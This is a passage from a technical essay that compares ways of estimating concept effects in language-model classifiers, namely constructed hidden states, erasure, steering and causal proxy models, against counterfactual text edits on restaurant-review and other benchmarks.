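| Service, negative to not mentioned | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
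| Ambiance, negative to not mentioned | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| Noise, negative to not mentioned | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Food, positive to not mentioned | −0.81 | −0.57 | −1.05 | −0.47 |
| Service, positive to not mentioned | −0.42 | −0.37 | −1.02 | −0.26 |
| Ambiance, positive to not mentioned | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Noise, positive to not mentioned | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

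Lemberger and Saillenfest describe the results from constructed states as well aligned with those from text edits. The signs all agree, and in both columns food has the largest effect of the four aspects when changed from negative to positive. But the constructed state overstates the effect of service by almost half. Across the four changes from negative to positive, its estimates differ from those of the text edits by 0.42 stars on average, compared with 0.08 for a matched review.

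On the eight changes to "not mentioned", erasure differs from the text edits by an average of 0.26 stars, compared with 0.15 for constructed states. Erasing an opinion from the hidden state is different from leaving it out of the review, as the results for service show. When people delete a bad opinion of the service, the predicted rating rises by 0.84, and when they delete a good one, it falls by 0.42, so the rating with service unmentioned is closer to the rating with good service than with bad. Erasure changes the rating by 1.05 and −1.02, which puts the erased state about halfway between the two. The constructed state is much closer to the edits, at 0.85 and −0.37, because its regression for "not mentioned" used reviews that don't mention the service.

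Neither method predicts well how the probabilities for an individual review will change, even where its average effect is close to the text edit's. For each review, the effect is a list of five changes in probability, one for each star rating, and the error is the distance between the text edit's list and the estimated one. This error is 0.71 for constructed states, 0.81 for matched reviews and 0.93 for random guesses. Constructed states estimate the size of the effect better than matched reviews, with an error of 0.41 against 0.49, but they estimate its direction slightly worse, with a cosine distance of 0.87 against 0.83. Random guesses have a cosine distance of 1.00.

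### The run that would split the gap

Because the logistic regression reads only a single vector, the whole gap comes from the difference between the edited text's vector and the constructed one. The vectors can differ in both of their parts. With primes for the edited text, the gap is

y(h'⊥, h'∥) − y(h⊥, h\*∥) = [y(h'⊥, h'∥) − y(h⊥, h'∥)] + [y(h⊥, h'∥) − y(h⊥, h\*∥)].

The first bracket is the total direct effect (TDE) with h∥ as the mediator. It measures the effect of whatever the edit changes outside the concept's directions. The second bracket is state error, which arises because the regression predicted the wrong value along those directions.

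Lemberger and Saillenfest report only the combined gap. To separate its two parts, one would have to compute y(h⊥, h'∥), which takes the concept's part from the edited text and the rest from the original. This would take little compute because BERT has already produced both vectors. For service, the gap is 1.36 − 2.02 = −0.66 stars. If the mixed vector gave an effect of 1.50, the TDE would be −0.14 and the state error −0.52.

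A large state error would be a reason to improve the regression, for instance by making it nonlinear. Better predictions of h∥ would not reduce a large TDE, however, because a large TDE would mean that the edit also acts outside the chosen directions.

Correlated opinions could produce both. Suppose a state has one entry for food and one for service, each 1 if good and −1 if bad, and the rating is their sum. Good and bad service are equally common, and the two entries match in three quarters of reviews. The average state is then (0.5, 1) for reviews with good service and (−0.5, −1) for reviews with bad service. The difference is (1, 2), so the direction for "service" also has a food component.

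Now take a review with good food and bad service, (1, −1), and change the service to good:

| State | Food | Service | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Service direction from the edited text, rest from the original | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Constructed by regression | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The constructed state represents the service correctly, but it also improves food that was already good. The gap is −1, made up of a TDE of −0.4 and a state error of −0.6. Such an error would explain why the constructed states overshoot on food, service and ambiance, but not why they fall short on noise. One could test this explanation on the real data by training a classifier to detect the opinion of the food and applying it to states constructed for a change in service.

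The same problem affects comparisons where nobody has a complete edit. Lemberger and Saillenfest also constructed gender-switched states for short biographies, which a classifier sorts into 28 occupations. Of the men's biographies that it correctly labels "interior designer" after the switch, it had labelled 38% "architect" before. With these states, they recovered eight of the ten pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues found by swapping gendered words. This agreement is encouraging, but a constructed state may also change any information it holds about a person's hobbies and earlier jobs, which the word swap leaves alone.

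### Steering along a direction

Steering adds αv, a multiple of a fixed vector v, to a hidden state, and estimates the effect as y(x, M(x) + αv) − y(x). A common choice for v is the difference between the average states of two groups of texts. In the restaurant example, this difference is (1, 2), and adding it to (1, −1) gives (2, 1), the same state that the regression gives.

If the regressions for both values have the same slopes, and we keep the part of h∥ that the regression doesn't predict, then switching the value adds the same vector to every state: b(z') − b(z), the difference between the group averages. Steering with that vector is therefore a simple version of constructing a state.

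The experimenter still has to choose the multiple α. In the example, α = 2/3 would give exactly the text edit's effect of 2, but the resulting state would have a food entry of 1.67 and a service entry of 0.33.

Researchers reported in 2026 that steering along one direction can have opposite effects in different conversations. An interaction between the steered component and the earlier conversation is enough to produce this. Suppose the output is y = mb, where m is the steered component and the earlier conversation sets b to 1 or −1. Adding 1 to m raises y by 1 in one conversation and lowers it by 1 in the other, so the average effect over the two is zero.

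The effect of a text edit might reverse too, so a reversal doesn't by itself show that steering has failed. If editing the text raises m by 1 in both conversations, it will have the same effects as steering. But the edit might raise m in one conversation and lower it in the other, which would mean the direction stands for different things in the two. Comparing M(x') − M(x) with v in each conversation would distinguish these cases.

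### Explainer scores

CEBaB and LIBERTy both score explanation methods by how well the methods predict the effect of a text edit on a model, so the total effect is the right answer by definition. A method that measured an indirect effect perfectly would still lose points whenever the total direct effect (TDE) wasn't zero.

Toker and colleagues note that many popular methods did no better than a simple matching baseline on CEBaB. Of the methods they tested on LIBERTy, only LEACE alters hidden states for individual texts. They ran it on posts in which people describe their symptoms, with three models they had trained to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The table averages the scores for those three models. Error distance is the mean of three measures of how far the estimated effect is from the reference. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes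 has the larger effect on the probability of a diagnosis.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Texts edited by a language model | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Matching on states of an encoder trained for the diagnosis | 0.29 | 0.79 |

LEACE comes last, but its scores vary a lot between models. Its error is 0.46 for T5, where it beats the edited texts, and 0.87 for Qwen-2.5. It also beats the edited texts at ranking symptoms by their average importance to a model, with 62% of pairs in the right order compared with 43%. Errors on single posts may partly cancel in those averages.

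We can't tell from these scores why LEACE does badly. Erasing information about a headache from a hidden state may not produce the state the model would have for a post without a headache, and erasure can't produce a state for the opposite edit, which adds a symptom. Correlated symptoms could also have the same effect as correlated opinions of food and service. Distinguishing these explanations would again require hidden states from the edited posts.

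The best method also uses hidden states, but only to choose texts. It looks for posts with the new symptom value that a trained DeBERTa encoder represents similarly to the original post, then runs the model under study on them without altering anything inside it. Its error is smallest, at 0.18, when the model under study is also a DeBERTa trained on the task. I think this is partly because the search then tends to pick posts that the model already treats alike, whether or not a person would consider them good matches.

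### Training a hidden state to carry the effect

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second network, the proxy, so that swapping part of its hidden state reproduces the effect of a text edit on the original network.

The proxy starts as a copy of the original network and is trained on two objectives. On an ordinary review, it should give the same prediction as the original network. The second objective uses three reviews. Suppose the first has bad service, the second is a version of it edited to have good service, and the third is any other review with good service. The proxy is run on the first review while a chosen part of its state is set to the value it has on the third review. Training pushes its prediction towards the original network's prediction for the second review.

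In the BERT proxy, each of CEBaB's four aspects has its own 192 entries of a 768-entry vector in the tenth layer. The swapped entries are the proxy's only source of information about the change in service, so they have to contain the relevant information. They also have to exclude details of the meal in the third review, since that review is about another meal.

After training, the effect can be estimated without edited text, as the proxy's prediction with the swap minus the original network's ordinary prediction. The table gives the error of the estimated effects on CEBaB, measured as the distance between lists of probability changes. For the last column, the original network's input was an edited review written by GPT-3.

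| Network explained | Best earlier method | Hidden-state swap in the proxy | Text edited by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Wu and colleagues trained the proxies in this table on human-edited reviews, which are unusually plentiful in CEBaB. They also trained proxies on pairs of separate reviews that happened to have the right labels. The LSTM's error then rose to 0.64, still below GPT-3's 0.76 with examples from such pairs.

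So a hidden-state swap can come close to a text edit, but here the model was trained to make the two agree. Their agreement doesn't show that the original network stores sentiment about the service in those 192 entries, or in any one place. The entries also aren't a separating set, because in the BERT proxy two more layers follow and other positions still carry information from the original review. Training has to bring the effect through those other routes (the TDE) close to zero for the kinds of edit in the data.

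A variant without any hidden-state intervention supports this reading. Wu and colleagues trained another proxy to respond to a special token added to the review, such as one that means "service becomes positive". This proxy scored about as well as the one that uses the swap, so the accuracy doesn't depend on where the proxy stores the concept.

The hidden-state proxy does have an advantage for explaining the proxy itself. Its error falls from 0.41 to 0.36 for GPT-2 and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the LSTM when measured against the proxy's own response to the edited text. It also predicts ratings about as well as the original network, and Wu and colleagues suggest using it in the network's place. In one example, they traced the prediction back to individual words through only the hidden-state entries for service. The words "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, as they should, but so did "delicious",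 which describes food rather than service.

### States that no text produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., ICLR 2026) raises the objection that a computed state may be one that no text would produce. If so, the model's response to that state may reveal little about how it handles real texts.

No real review produces the constructed state (2, 1), because every real review in that model has a food entry of 1 or −1. If the rating is the sum of the entries, the only error is that the estimated effect of better service is 3 instead of 2. But suppose a later unit subtracts 5 from the rating whenever the food entry exceeds 1.5. The constructed state switches this unit on, although no real review would, and the estimated effect becomes −2.

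An unusual state does no harm if the later layers don't use the entries that make it unusual, because the output is then the same as for a normal state. The risk also depends on how much of the network comes after the intervention. In Lemberger and Saillenfest's experiments, only a logistic regression follows, so there are no dormant units for the intervention to activate. An intervention in an early layer of a large model is followed by much more computation that could produce unexpected effects.

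It is difficult to show that a constructed state is realistic. Lemberger and Saillenfest trained a linear classifier to recognise gender or race, and its predictions for the constructed state and the edited text matched in 91% to 95% of cases. This shows that the constructed state has the new gender or race value, but not that the rest of the state is normal. A stricter test would train a classifier to distinguish constructed states from real ones. It would probably detect states built with the regression version, because their h∥ always lies exactly on the regression line, while real states scatter around it.

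Avitan and colleagues respond by translating the altered state back into text. People can then read what the intervention changed, and a model can process the new text without any intervention on its hidden states. This turns the hidden-state intervention into a text edit, whose effect is a total effect.

Translating an altered state into text can also hide the fact that the state is impossible. If the decoder tends to produce plausible sentences, it may turn the state into the nearest ordinary text, and the model's output for that text will be normal even if its output for the state was not. To check for this, one can encode the translated text again and measure how far its state is from the altered one. It also helps to translate the unaltered state, since the decoder may cause some of the changes in wording.

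In a small experiment with such translations, Lemberger and Saillenfest switched gender in the vectors for single words and looked up the nearest other word. "Bridesmaids" became "groomsmen" and "heir" became "heiress", as one would want. But "dress" became "jersey", "hairstyle" became "goatee" and "feminist" became "marxist". An editor asked to change only the gender of a text wouldn't make those last three replacements, and a reader couldn't tell from a single number for the effect of gender that the intervention had made them.
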